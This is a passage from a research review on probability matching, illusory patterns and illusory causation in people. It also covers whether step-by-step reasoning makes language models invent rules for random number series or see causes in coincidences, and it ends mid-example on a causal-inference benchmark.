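One explanation is that people look for a pattern in the sequence and sometimes predict the less likely outcome because they think they have found one. If so, they should do better when something stops them from searching, as Wolford and colleagues reported in 2004. Participants who had to remember the last three digits on the screen chose the more likely outcome more often than participants who only made predictions. A task comparing shapes had no such benefit, so the researchers argued that people search for patterns using verbal memory, which the digits had occupied.

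The original study had only ten people in each group. Schulze, James and colleagues (2019), in *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, preregistered their analysis and repeated the experiment with 162 people, who made 500 predictions each. In the last 100 trials, the digit group chose the more likely outcome slightly less often than the control group, a difference of −0.11 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to 0.27). The original estimate was 1.09 in the other direction. The digit group's memory accuracy was 85% in both studies, so an easier memory task doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy.

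The digit group did somewhat better than the control group at the Australian site, though not significantly, and significantly worse at the Canadian site. Each group had only 25 to 32 people per site, so either laboratory working alone might have reached a different conclusion. The replication doesn't rule out the search explanation, because people may still search for patterns while holding three digits in mind. But it removes the main experimental evidence that people predict random sequences better when they have less capacity to think.

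Other evidence for searching is correlational. In 2008 Gaissmaier and Schooler found that people who matched probabilities on a random sequence were more likely to find a pattern when there was one. They also found that some people matched by using a simpler strategy, repeating a prediction after a success and switching after a failure. Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu (2023), in *Cognitive limitation or sophistication?*, likewise found that people who matched on random sequences were better at identifying real patterns. Matching had no credible association with thinking style, intelligence or memory capacity, so the people who saw patterns in noise weren't simply the ones who thought more, or less, analytically.

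In signal detection terms, the searchers have more false positives but also more detections. Whether searching is a mistake depends on how often sequences contain patterns. If the green light comes on 70% of the time, matching is 12 percentage points less accurate on a random sequence than always predicting green, while finding a perfect pattern is 30 points more accurate. Someone who could find every such pattern immediately would therefore benefit from searching if more than 29% of sequences had one. People who give up early can miss real patterns. In *Maximizing as satisficing*, Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell coded the discussions of groups working on a prediction task and found that those who missed real patterns had tended to accept always predicting the more likely outcome as good enough.

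There is also good evidence that some matching comes from thinking too little. Koehler and James hid a coin under one cup in each of ten pairs, using a die with seven green faces and three red ones to choose the colour. Participants made all ten guesses before seeing any result, so they had no sequence to search for patterns. Many still guessed green seven times and red three times. When the researchers then described this strategy and the alternative of guessing green every time, over 40% of these participants said that the alternative would earn more.

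In a second study, participants who compared the strategies before guessing were more likely to choose green every time, and less likely to match, than those who hadn't. This is experimental evidence that thinking can help, but the researchers had also shown participants the better strategy. People who thought for longer on their own might never have considered it.

### Explaining why

When people try to explain something, they look for a general rule. This usually helps them learn, but it can mislead them when the rule has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), asked 240 people to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had a unique colour, a feature suited to a hot or a cold climate, and three irrelevant features. For half the participants, climate predicted the category perfectly. For the others, it predicted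 the wrong category for two of the ten vehicles, so they could sort every vehicle correctly only by learning individual vehicles, for instance by their colours.

After each guess, participants saw the correct category and had seven seconds to study the vehicle. Some had to explain aloud why it might belong there, and the rest said whatever they were thinking. They went through the list until they got every vehicle right, up to 15 times. When climate was misleading, 52% of the explainers never got a perfect score, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When climate was reliable, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference wasn't significant.

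Both groups had the same amount of time and both talked, so the extra errors came from what participants were trying to do, not from how long they thought. But being told to explain may have led participants to assume there was something to explain, so the researchers ran a second experiment. In it, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity, and the control group knew from the start that they would have to explain each person's behaviour later. Explaining during the task still increased errors by about half a standard deviation when patterns in age and personality had exceptions, and the additional errors were mainly on those exceptions. It had no significant effect when the patterns were reliable.

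The evidence on how long the harm lasts is less clear. In the fifth and last round of the published experiment, explainers still made more errors on the exceptions. *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2011) describes an earlier version with 188 participants, in which the harm shrank over four rounds.

These experiments tested how people overextend a real pattern, since the misleading rule was still right 80% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest that explaining chance events could reinforce superstitions and conspiracy theories, but they did not test this. They cite a study more closely related to false causes. Students who were asked to explain causal claims were later more likely to defend such claims by describing a possible mechanism, and to ignore evidence about whether the cause and effect occurred together.

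### Analytic thinking and strange beliefs

Pennycook and colleagues (2012) found that people who think more analytically tend to hold fewer paranormal beliefs, and Swami and colleagues (2014) found the same for conspiracy beliefs. *Connecting the dots* reports that people who see patterns in random stimuli are more likely to believe in conspiracies and the supernatural. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* cites similar correlations for people with strong illusions in the contingency task.

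These correlations don't show that thinking harder would change anyone's mind, because education or trust in institutions might influence both how people think and what they believe. Swami and colleagues also ran experiments that used a word task or a hard-to-read questionnaire to try to make people think more analytically, and reported that this weakened conspiracy beliefs. In 2024 Većkalov and colleagues repeated two of these experiments with much larger samples and found no effect. Even a successful experiment of this kind would be weak evidence about whether thinking harder affects the patterns people see in noise, because people pick up conspiracy theories largely from others and don't have to find the pattern themselves.

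### Giving models the tasks on which thinking hurts people

If putting thoughts into words interferes with some kinds of human learning, step-by-step reasoning might do the same to a language model. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning on six tasks that people had done worse on when they deliberated. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are now several generations old.

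In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters from an artificial grammar and had to say whether a new string came from the same grammar. Each grammar was a network of points joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter, and following the arrows from start to finish spelled out a string. Half the new strings came from the same grammar, and the other half were valid strings with one letter replaced. The researchers made 4,400 problems from 100 grammars. People can often do such tasks without being able to explain how, and in some studies, though not all, they do worse when told to look for rules they can put into words.

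The other task relevant to pattern-finding was a version of the vehicle experiment, with 240 lists of ten vehicles. One feature predicted the category 80% of the time, three were irrelevant, and a unique licence plate identified each vehicle. The model went through each list up to 15 times, with its earlier guesses and the correct answers still in the prompt.

| Model | Grammar accuracy, direct answer | Grammar accuracy, with reasoning | Passes to learn vehicles, direct answer | Passes to learn vehicles, with reasoning |
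|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would give 50% on the grammars. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose small gain wasn't significant. Three other Llama models, which scored closer to 50% even when answering directly, lost about two points each. Liu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 440 of the problems. It scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%. GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points when it reasoned is better evidence about reasoning than this 36-point gap, which compares two different models.

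On the vehicle task, GPT-4o with reasoning plateaued at about eight out of ten, the score for following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. The correct answers were in its prompt, and when it answered directly, it usually used them by the second or third pass. Strongly worded instructions to match licence plates removed the disadvantage of reasoning. The model could therefore reason its way to the right answers, but by default it focused on the general rule, much like the human explainers. The comparison is inexact because the human control group also thought aloud, while the models' control condition had no written reasoning.

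Both tasks contain something real to learn, so neither measures how often a model finds patterns in noise. The grammar results are also given as overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether reasoning led models to accept more invalid strings or reject more valid ones. And the researchers chose tasks where they had reason to expect harm, so their results are a poor guide to how often reasoning hurts. Even so, reasoning consistently hurt performance on only three of the six tasks, the third being face recognition. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from about 53% to 94% on one set of statements, and it mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features. In those tasks a model can write down each step and check it, which it can't do with a letter grammar it has only seen in examples.

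Researchers have since reported similar results with later models, mostly by comparing one model with another. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) found that GPT-4o generally learned two artificial grammars more accurately than the reasoning model o3-mini. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Jin, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models to work out the hidden rules of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games from records of play. Some of the rules were unusual. Most models identified over 90% of the ordinary rules. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

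Jin and colleagues' comparison was uneven. Their reasoning version of DeepSeek had 32 billion parameters, a small fraction of DeepSeek-V3's size, and GPT-4o was one of the models tested while also judging whether answers matched the true rules. The paper also includes a mathematical model in which each reasoning step moves the answer closer to the truth on average but adds some random error. As reasoning gets longer, total error first falls, then rises once the added error outweighs the progress. This result follows from the model's assumptions, which might not hold for an AI that checks its work well enough to remove errors.

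Results from 2026 are more mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker intends but sometimes made them abandon correct first intuitions about simple physics. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tests whether models adapt their behaviour to experience unprompted, and reasoning didn't appear to be a handicap there. Of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1 came first with 65%, GPT-5 third with 63%, and GPT-4o thirteenth with 50%. These models differ in age and training too, so the ranking doesn't show that reasoning helped. It suggests that newer reasoning models can pick up unstated regularities at least as well as the older models that beat o1-preview and o3-mini on grammars.

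## Do reasoning models invent rules for random number sequences?

Random number series are a more direct test than letter grammars or vehicle categories of whether reasoning models find rules in pure noise.

Ishikawa and colleagues generated 724 series of integers, showed models five terms of each, and asked them to explain the regularity in one sentence. Of these, 262 followed a simple rule. They were arithmetic or geometric, or their differences grew by a fixed amount, as in 4, 7, 11, 16, 22. Another 262 were of the same types but had one term changed by 1. The remaining 200 were random, and half of those always increased.

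Of the five models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking were reasoning models, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 were not. Each model answered once per series, and o3 graded all 3,620 answers.

### Rules that fit noise

On the 100 random series that did not have to increase, the published success rates were 52% for o3, 43% for o4-mini, 31% for Gemini, 8% for GPT-4.1 and 0% for Llama. These successes include both "random" answers and rules that merely fitted the numbers, so subtracting the "random" answers gives the number of fitted rules.

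| Model | Rule the numbers contradict | Rule that fits | "Random" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly half of o3's successes were rules that happened to fit noise. The split is approximate because the grader could have counted statements like "there is no regularity" as correct descriptions. The overlap is probably small, since o3 classified all three such statements as "random" in a small trial of the grading.

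If every reported rule counts as a false positive, the rates are 72% for o3, 86% for o4-mini, 83% for Gemini, 95% for GPT-4.1 and 100% for Llama. The reasoning models still do better, but their average lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 17. They also gave far more rules that fit, 67 in 300 answers against 3 in 200. One would expect this if reasoning helps a model both discard rules that the data contradict and find rules that fit by chance.

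For the series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3's answer was that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 each time and those in even positions rise by 24. Only two numbers are in even positions, and any two numbers differ by some amount, so the second half of the answer doesn't show a pattern. The numbers in odd positions do fall by a constant amount, but by coincidence. Three random numbers from 1 to 99 form an arithmetic progression about one time in 200, so among 100 random series there is about a 40% chance that at least one has this property. Many other coincidences could also have been offered as a rule.

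Some of the rules that fit are elaborate. In the grading trial, o3's rule for 85, 1, 3, 34, 1 started from the digits of 85. Their greatest common divisor is 1 and their difference is 3. Their sum is 13, the digits of 13 add up to 4, and writing the 3 and the 4 together gives 34. The greatest common divisor of 3 and 4 is 1 again. Gemini's rule was that the numbers after 85 are the first, fourth and ninth Fibonacci numbers, followed by the first again. Both rules are correct for all five numbers, so rechecking them would not show that they are spurious.

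Other rules fit only because they include exceptions. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, Gemini listed the first two numbers outright, described the rest as the squares of 3, 5 and 7, and added 2 to the last square. Ishikawa and colleagues accepted this as a correct description, although only 9 and 25 follow the rule without an exception.

### Allowing the answer "random"

The phrase "the regularity" in the prompt implied that there was one, so Ishikawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that let models call a series random if they found no significant regularity. The results for the same 100 random series were very different.

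| Model | Rule the numbers contradict | Rule that fits | "Random" | Fall in rules reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 6% | 7% | 87% | 59 points |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 3% | 4% | 93% | 79 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 70% | 0% | 30% | 13 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 78 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 86 points |

Changing the wording shifted the rate at which every model except Gemini reported rules by at least three times the original 17-point gap between reasoning and ordinary models. It also nearly closed that gap for o3, which reported rules for 13% of the series after the change, compared with 14% for Llama and 17% for GPT-4.1. With 100 series, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

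Gemini kept giving rules that the numbers contradicted, and it is unclear why. Long reasoning evidently wasn't enough to make it answer "random", though it had that option.

Of the 20 rules that o3 and o4-mini still reported, 11 fitted the numbers. GPT-4.1 and Llama still reported 31, none of which fitted.

Reasoning made more difference on random series that always increase, which look more orderly. Even when "random" was an allowed answer, GPT-4.1 gave a contradicted rule for 54% of these series and Llama for 80%, compared with 15% for o3 and 9% for o4-mini. Gemini was again the exception among the reasoning models, at 60%. GPT-4.1 and Llama may recognise noise mainly when it looks messy.

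### Series with one altered term

Allowing the models to answer "random" barely affected their performance on series with an obvious rule. All five still explained every arithmetic series and at least 98% of the geometric ones. But those patterns are so easy that they can't show whether a model has become too quick to give up, so the series with one altered term are a better test.

Under the original prompt, no model called any of these series random. The reasoning models gave acceptable descriptions of 50% to 66% of them, compared with 10% for GPT-4.1 and 13% for Llama. A typical mistake was to ignore the altered term. For example, o3 described 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 as an arithmetic progression with steps of eight, though the last step is seven. Subtracting 25 from 32 is enough to catch this error, and the reasoning models' large lead suggests they were better at such checks.

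An acceptable description could still contain a false pattern. For 1, −5, 25, −125, 626, Gemini correctly said that the numbers were powers of −5 except that the fifth was one too large. But for 6, 14, 23, 30, 38, o4-mini said that the series grows by 8, 9 and 7 in a repeating cycle, which treats the altered number as part of the rule. In the grading trial, the researchers accepted an answer from Gemini that a series grows by amounts from "a repeating four-step cycle". Any five numbers fit that description, because there are only four gaps between them.

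When the new wording allowed "random" as an answer, o4-mini gave it for 59 of the 100 altered series with steadily growing differences, and o3 for 33. Because "random" counted as a success, the published success rates on these series rose from 64% to 86% for o4-mini and to 84% for o3. If those answers are excluded, since a series one unit away from a simple rule is hardly random, acceptable descriptions fell from 64 to 27 for o4-mini and from 64 to 51 for o3. The new wording had made both models miss some real but imperfect patterns. Results on the altered arithmetic and geometric series showed no consistent loss.

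### Why o3 gave rules that it later rejected

Under the original prompt, o3 proposed 72 rules for the random series, but it rejected 48 when it graded them. Ishikawa and colleagues take this as evidence that o3 produces false patterns even when it can recognise them as wrong.

The comparison is not quite fair to o3, because grading was easier: the grader had a specific rule to check, and its prompt also stated how the series had come about. But the results from the second prompt, which allowed o3 to answer "random", support the researchers' reading. The number of contradicted rules fell by 42, from 48 to 6, so o3 must usually have been able to detect that it had no good rule. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that models are under an implicit compulsion to answer whatever the user asks. If so, more reasoning wouldn't necessarily help with those 42 series, because o3 had already reasoned enough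 to detect the problem.

People also propose rules that fit only part of the evidence. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructed the rules behind people's answers to visual puzzles. In one puzzle, the most common wrong answer matched a rule that worked for the first two examples but not the third. GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake when it described 5, 8, 14, 24, 31 as adding 3 and 6 alternately, which fits only the first three numbers.

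### Limits of the experiment

The experiment compared different models, not different amounts of reasoning, and the results don't include how long any chain of thought was. Two reasoning models can also differ widely: under the second prompt, the false-rule rate was 70% for Gemini and 7% for o4-mini.

The requirement to answer in one sentence may also have mattered, because it left little room for caveats. Given a paragraph, a model might have offered a rule with the caveat that it was probably a coincidence.

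The grading is another source of error. In the trial, o3 gave the same grade as the researchers to 17 of 21 answers. Three of its four mistakes only confused two categories that both count as success. In the fourth, it rejected Gemini's Fibonacci rule, which does fit. One serious error in 21 is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 76%. o3 also graded its own answers, so it may have missed the same contradictions when grading that it missed when answering, which would inflate its results.

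### Newer models and larger reasoning budgets

The models in this experiment are more than a year old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models or a test that varies the reasoning budget on random series, though several recent studies address parts of the question.

*Pattern over Pixels* (2026) reports a test similar to the one with altered terms. Models wrote code to reproduce an image in which one element broke a repeated pattern, and the researchers counted how often the code made the exception follow the pattern. ChatGPT-5.3 did this in 93% of the cases where it used no reasoning tokens, which were more than half of the total. The rate was 41% with about 64 reasoning tokens and nearly the same, 40%, with about 149. But the model chose when to reason, so it may have reasoned mainly on images where the exception was easier to see.

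*HalluWorld* (2026) provides the closest evidence from deliberately varying how much models reason. It tested models on questions about a simulated grid world whose true state the researchers knew. GPT-5.5 gave false answers about 5% of the time at every setting from no reasoning to high reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose slightly, from 7.2% without thinking to between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. Its error rate on causal questions rose more, from 19.7% without thinking to 25.0% at the lowest thinking budget and 27.1% at the highest. These questions have definite answers, so they don't test what a model does when there is no pattern to find.

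Rule-discovery games show how readily models commit to a rule, although a rule always exists in them. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) told models that three numbers "conform to a simple rule" and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) used a similar game with words and found that reasoning models generally did better than ordinary ones. The most successful models looked for examples that would disprove their current idea.

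In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) had models work out hidden rules about playing cards, such as "only red cards". On each turn, the model played a card, learned whether the rule allowed it, and stated its best guess at the rule and its confidence. It lost points if it made a formal guess that was wrong. All the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time.

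Louapre ran the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, at low and high reasoning settings. It wrote 1,000 to 1,400 tokens per turn at the low setting and more than 15,000 at the high setting after the first few turns. When it reported 90% confidence, it made a formal guess a third of the time at the low setting and over 60% of the time at the high setting. Its average score rose from about 13 to 14. More reasoning made the model more likely to guess at the same reported confidence, but it may also have improved the guesses, which could partly justify guessing more often.

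Models in this game also added false details to true rules. In one round, where the rule was that ranks repeat in pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 found the rule but also claimed that odd positions must be spades, that even positions must be diamonds, and that each rank could appear only twice. The accepted cards did alternate between spades and diamonds, but only because of which cards Haiku had played. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar error by o3 on a visual puzzle. o3's rule was to delete the most common colour, which worked on the examples only because the shape to be removed happened to be that colour each time.

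An agent can also come to believe a false rule because it succeeded by chance. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved a level of the puzzle game ARC-AGI-3 by luck and took this as confirmation of its mistaken theory of the game.

Models don't turn every coincidence into a rule, though. In *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), models reviewed records of an agent's moves on a board and proposed safeguards against its mistakes. In 15 of 60 cases, one model invented a rule against returning to an occupied square, which many board games have but this task did not. When the researchers planted repeated squares, it invented the rule in 13 of 60 cases. When they planted equally noticeable patterns that no familiar game forbids, such as moves that shared a column or followed a diagonal, it invented no rule in any of 180 cases. The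 model seems to have invented rules only when a pattern suggested a plausible one.

After the researchers added a sentence excluding unstated rules, the model still remarked on the repeated squares, but it now called them poor strategy rather than a violation. The sentence didn't mention declining to answer, so wording other than permission to abstain can also prevent a false rule.

### Producing random sequences

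Researchers have more often asked models to produce randomness than to recognise it. People inventing coin flips switch between heads and tails too often, about 60% of the time, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) found that older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 often exaggerate this habit. Even at settings that make the output more varied, most switched about five times in eight flips, or 70% of the time. Over 94% of their sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% for people.

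Newer models also favour certain numbers. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models chose ±3 and ±7 too often when asked for a random integer from −10 to 10, but most produced four-digit PINs almost evenly. These biases differ enough between models that *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) uses lists of 294 "random" integers to tell 51 models apart.

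Reasoning can help a model generate random numbers if the model uses it to carry out an algorithm. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), sufficiently powerful models can produce fairly good random numbers by working through the steps of a random-number generator in their chain of thought. This method doesn't require the model to judge what looks random.

A model that shared the human bias when judging sequences would see patterns in ordinary streaks. About 77% of sequences of 20 fair flips contain at least four heads or four tails in a row. But a model's bias when generating sequences is weak evidence that it has the same bias when judging them. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that Llama 3 switched between heads and tails 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters and 38% when it didn't, so its output depended heavily on the format and can't simply reflect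 a fixed idea of what random flips look like.

In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether coin flips came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. It had to answer at once, without reasoning. As they lengthened a repeating pattern, the model switched abruptly from confident "random" answers to confident "non-random" ones. The researchers argue that such jumps suggest the model picks a single hypothesis instead of weighing several.

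Much newer models may do the same. In a number game, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 all inferred "odd numbers" from 15, 39 and 35. *CogGym* attributes their agreement to committing to the first compact rule that fits. People hedged between that rule and the simpler idea that the next number would be close to those they had seen.

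## Does reasoning make models see causes where events are unrelated?

Researchers have tested how AI models judge causes using two kinds of material. Some tests use patient records, from which it is possible to calculate whether a drug made a difference. Others use stories about workplaces and businesses, where the cause can't be known for certain. Only a few of these experiments changed how much a model reasoned.

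### Treatments that make no difference

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models the contingency judgment task that psychologists use with people. They generated 1,000 sets of medical records, each covering 20 to 100 patients. Within each set, patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment, so ΔP, the difference between the two recovery rates, was zero. Some treatments were invented ("Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn"), some were unnamed, some came from alternative medicine, and some were established, such as paracetamol for fever. The model played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment from 0 to 100, where 0 meant "non-effective" and 50 meant "quite effective".

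The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. An earlier paper with the same title, by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), found similar averages from one answer per scenario. In that paper, GPT-4o mini never answered 0, while Claude did in 12.1% of cases and Gemini in 28.5%. If every rating above 0 counts as a false positive, the false-positive rates are 100% for GPT-4o mini, about 88% for Claude and about 72% for Gemini.

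That standard is too strict. In the published sample scenario, 13 of 26 treated patients recovered, as did 3 of 6 untreated ones. With so few untreated patients, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 23 percentage points. A reader who assumes that the treatment can't do harm, and that every possible size of benefit is equally likely beforehand, should still expect a benefit of about 17 points after seeing these records. That makes a low rating above zero defensible, but not an average of 76. Prior knowledge could justify a high rating for paracetamol, but the models rated invented and unnamed treatments at least as highly as familiar ones.

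The sample scenario also has features that encourage the illusion in people. Most of the patients took the medicine, and the list begins with 13 who took it and recovered and ends with the 13 who took it and stayed ill. Carro and colleagues suggest testing whether the order matters.

Neither paper tested a condition with reasoning. The prompt allowed only a number as the answer, so the models had to judge up to 100 records without writing down any counts. A model that could first write out the four totals would probably do better, because calculating ΔP from them takes only two divisions and a subtraction. But a model could also use reasoning to explain away the result. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes people who kept believing in a cause, despite data showing no relationship, by assuming that an additional mechanism was at work.

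Asking for only a number may have inflated the ratings. In the 2024 paper, the same models also wrote news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between air quality in a Hawaiian town and interest in avocado toast. GPT-4o mini, which never rated a treatment zero, wrote a causal headline for 35% of the abstracts, and Claude did so for 17.5%. A headline lets a model write "linked to" instead of claiming a cause, which a scale of effectiveness doesn't allow, but the abstracts and the medical records also differ in many other ways.

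### Choosing between a large group and a small one

Mai and colleagues tested nine models and about 100 people on each of three tasks. In the first, participants read 39 statements about the behaviour of animals from two communities and chose which community a new teammate should come from. The larger community had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so 69% of the acts were good in both. In the second, participants chose between two companies' shares. One company had 16 positive reports and 8 negative ones, and the other had 8 and 4. In the third, participants rated how strongly two events in a story were connected, on a scale from 1 to 7.

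| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company | Rated link between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama-8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
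| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues treated an even split as neutral in the two choice tasks. They counted a preference for the larger group as an illusory association between that group and good behaviour. But the larger group may simply be the better bet. Suppose that before reading anything, a participant considers every rate of good behaviour from 0 to 100% equally likely. The expected rate after reading is then (good acts + 1) / (all acts + 2), which gives

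larger community: 19/28 = 0.679

smaller community: 10/15 = 0.667

The same formula gives 0.654 for the larger company and 0.643 for the smaller one. The differences are tiny, but the task requires a choice, so a perfect reasoner with this prior would choose the larger group every time. By the researchers' measure, that would be the strongest possible illusion. For the same reason, a figure of 5% shows that a model's preference was consistent but doesn't measure how strong it was.

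The researchers also ran a control in which the larger group was slightly worse. The larger community had 16 good acts and 8 bad ones (67% good), while the smaller had 9 and 4 (69%). The larger company had 14 positive reports and 8 negative ones (64% positive), while the smaller had 8 and 4 (67%). With the same prior, the smaller group is the better choice in both tasks. The four models in this test still usually chose the larger group, picking the smaller one between 22% and 41% of the time. The exception was Llama-8B in the company task, which chose the smaller company 57% of the time.

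This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. A participant might start with a firmer expectation that groups are about half good, as if they had already seen three good acts and three bad ones from each community. They would then estimate the share of good acts at 0.633 for the larger community and 0.632 for the smaller, so the larger one would again be the better choice. For the companies, the starting expectation would have to be equivalent to five good reports and five bad ones. Choosing the larger group would be stronger evidence against the models in a control where that group was clearly worse.

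Another control shows that the models do use proportions. When the two groups had about the same number of statements, but about 54% were positive for one group and 67% to 69% for the other, the models favored the group with the higher rate in seven of eight comparisons, usually choosing it 60% to 80% of the time. They seem to combine the proportion of positive statements with their number. Their explanations often cite one group's larger number of positive statements, which is a poor reason to think that group is better, even if it sometimes leads to a defensible choice.

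### Suspicious coincidences

The third task is more relevant to false causes. In one story, the number of emails between your boss and a coworker jumps the day before you are refused a promotion. In the other, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and all three companies later raise their prices. The models' average rating was 5.37, about 24% higher than people's.

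The researchers' choice of 4, "uncertain", as the neutral point is again open to question. If competitors raise prices together soon after their families have met, a competition authority would have reason to look into it, so a rating of 5 is defensible. A fairer test is to compare a model's rating of the coincidence with its ratings of stronger and weaker evidence. Mai and colleagues wrote one set of stories in which the timing made a link less likely, for instance because the promotion decision came before the emails, and another in which records showed that the coworker had influenced the decision.

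| Model | Timing argues against a link | Coincidence only | Direct evidence of a link | Position of the coincidence between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 | 83% |
| Llama-8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 | 47% |

The models clearly responded to evidence, but three of the four rated a coincidence much closer to documented influence than to a link that the timing made implausible. This comparison doesn't depend on 4 being the correct answer, so it is better evidence that these models read too much into coincidences. Eight further stories gave similar results, and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.17 over all ten, but those stories mostly repeat one plot, in which someone contacts a decision-maker shortly before a decision. People didn't rate the versions with stronger or weaker evidence, so it is unclear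 whether they would place the coincidences lower than the models did.

### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

Mai and colleagues repeated the three tasks with "Let's think step by step" at the end of each prompt. Reasoning brought the models closer to people on all three tasks, and in the story task it made them less inclined to see a cause. Their average in that task fell from 5.37, which was 24% above people's, to about 4.8, which was 11% above. In the choice tasks, the gap between models and people narrowed from 31 percentage points to 20 for communities and from 9 to 6 for companies.

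The story ratings could have fallen because of better sensitivity or only a stricter criterion. Step-by-step ratings of the stories with direct evidence would help separate the two, but the paper reports none. It also doesn't measure how much the models wrote. Its averages for the two conditions may cover different models, since its discussion of step-by-step reasoning mentions three GPT models and the main experiment had four.

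The researchers also discarded non-committal answers. This makes the averages easier to compare, but it excludes "there is no way to tell", which is arguably the best response to these stories. Most models had few or no answers discarded. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the most, leaving 90 usable story ratings out of 100.

That model is the only one in the study that was trained specifically to write long reasoning and has a close counterpart that wasn't. DeepSeek made it by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. The resulting model rated the stories 4.14 on average, against 5.94 for Llama-8B. It also chose the smaller community more often (28% against 17%) but the smaller company less often (37% against 48%). The two models also differ in their other training, so the large difference in story ratings can't be attributed to reasoning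 alone. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 can also reason before answering, but the paper doesn't give their reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 had the second-highest story rating of all the models.

Telling models what to think about had a clearer effect. In another condition, the researchers told three small models to count each group's good and bad statements in the choice tasks and compare the proportions. The DeepSeek model chose the smaller community 50% of the time, up from 28%, while Llama-8B rose only from 17% to 25%. For the stories, the researchers asked the models for alternative explanations and evidence on both sides. Ratings fell from 5.94 to 4.90 for Llama-8B, from 5.12 to 3.80 for Gemma and from 4.14 to 3.44 for the DeepSeek model. A model may therefore need to know which calculation or comparison to make before extra reasoning helps it much. These prompts also more or less told the models what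 the researchers wanted, for example that two groups with equal proportions are equal.

### Correlations that leave the cause open

Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions, removes the need to choose a neutral baseline. Each question lists which variables in an abstract system are correlated and which are independent, then asks whether a causal claim follows. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal arrangement that fits the list (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025, *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*).

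Suppose that A, B and C are all correlated with one another, but A and C are independent once B is known. Does A directly cause B? Three arrangements fit these facts:

A → B → C

A ← B ← C

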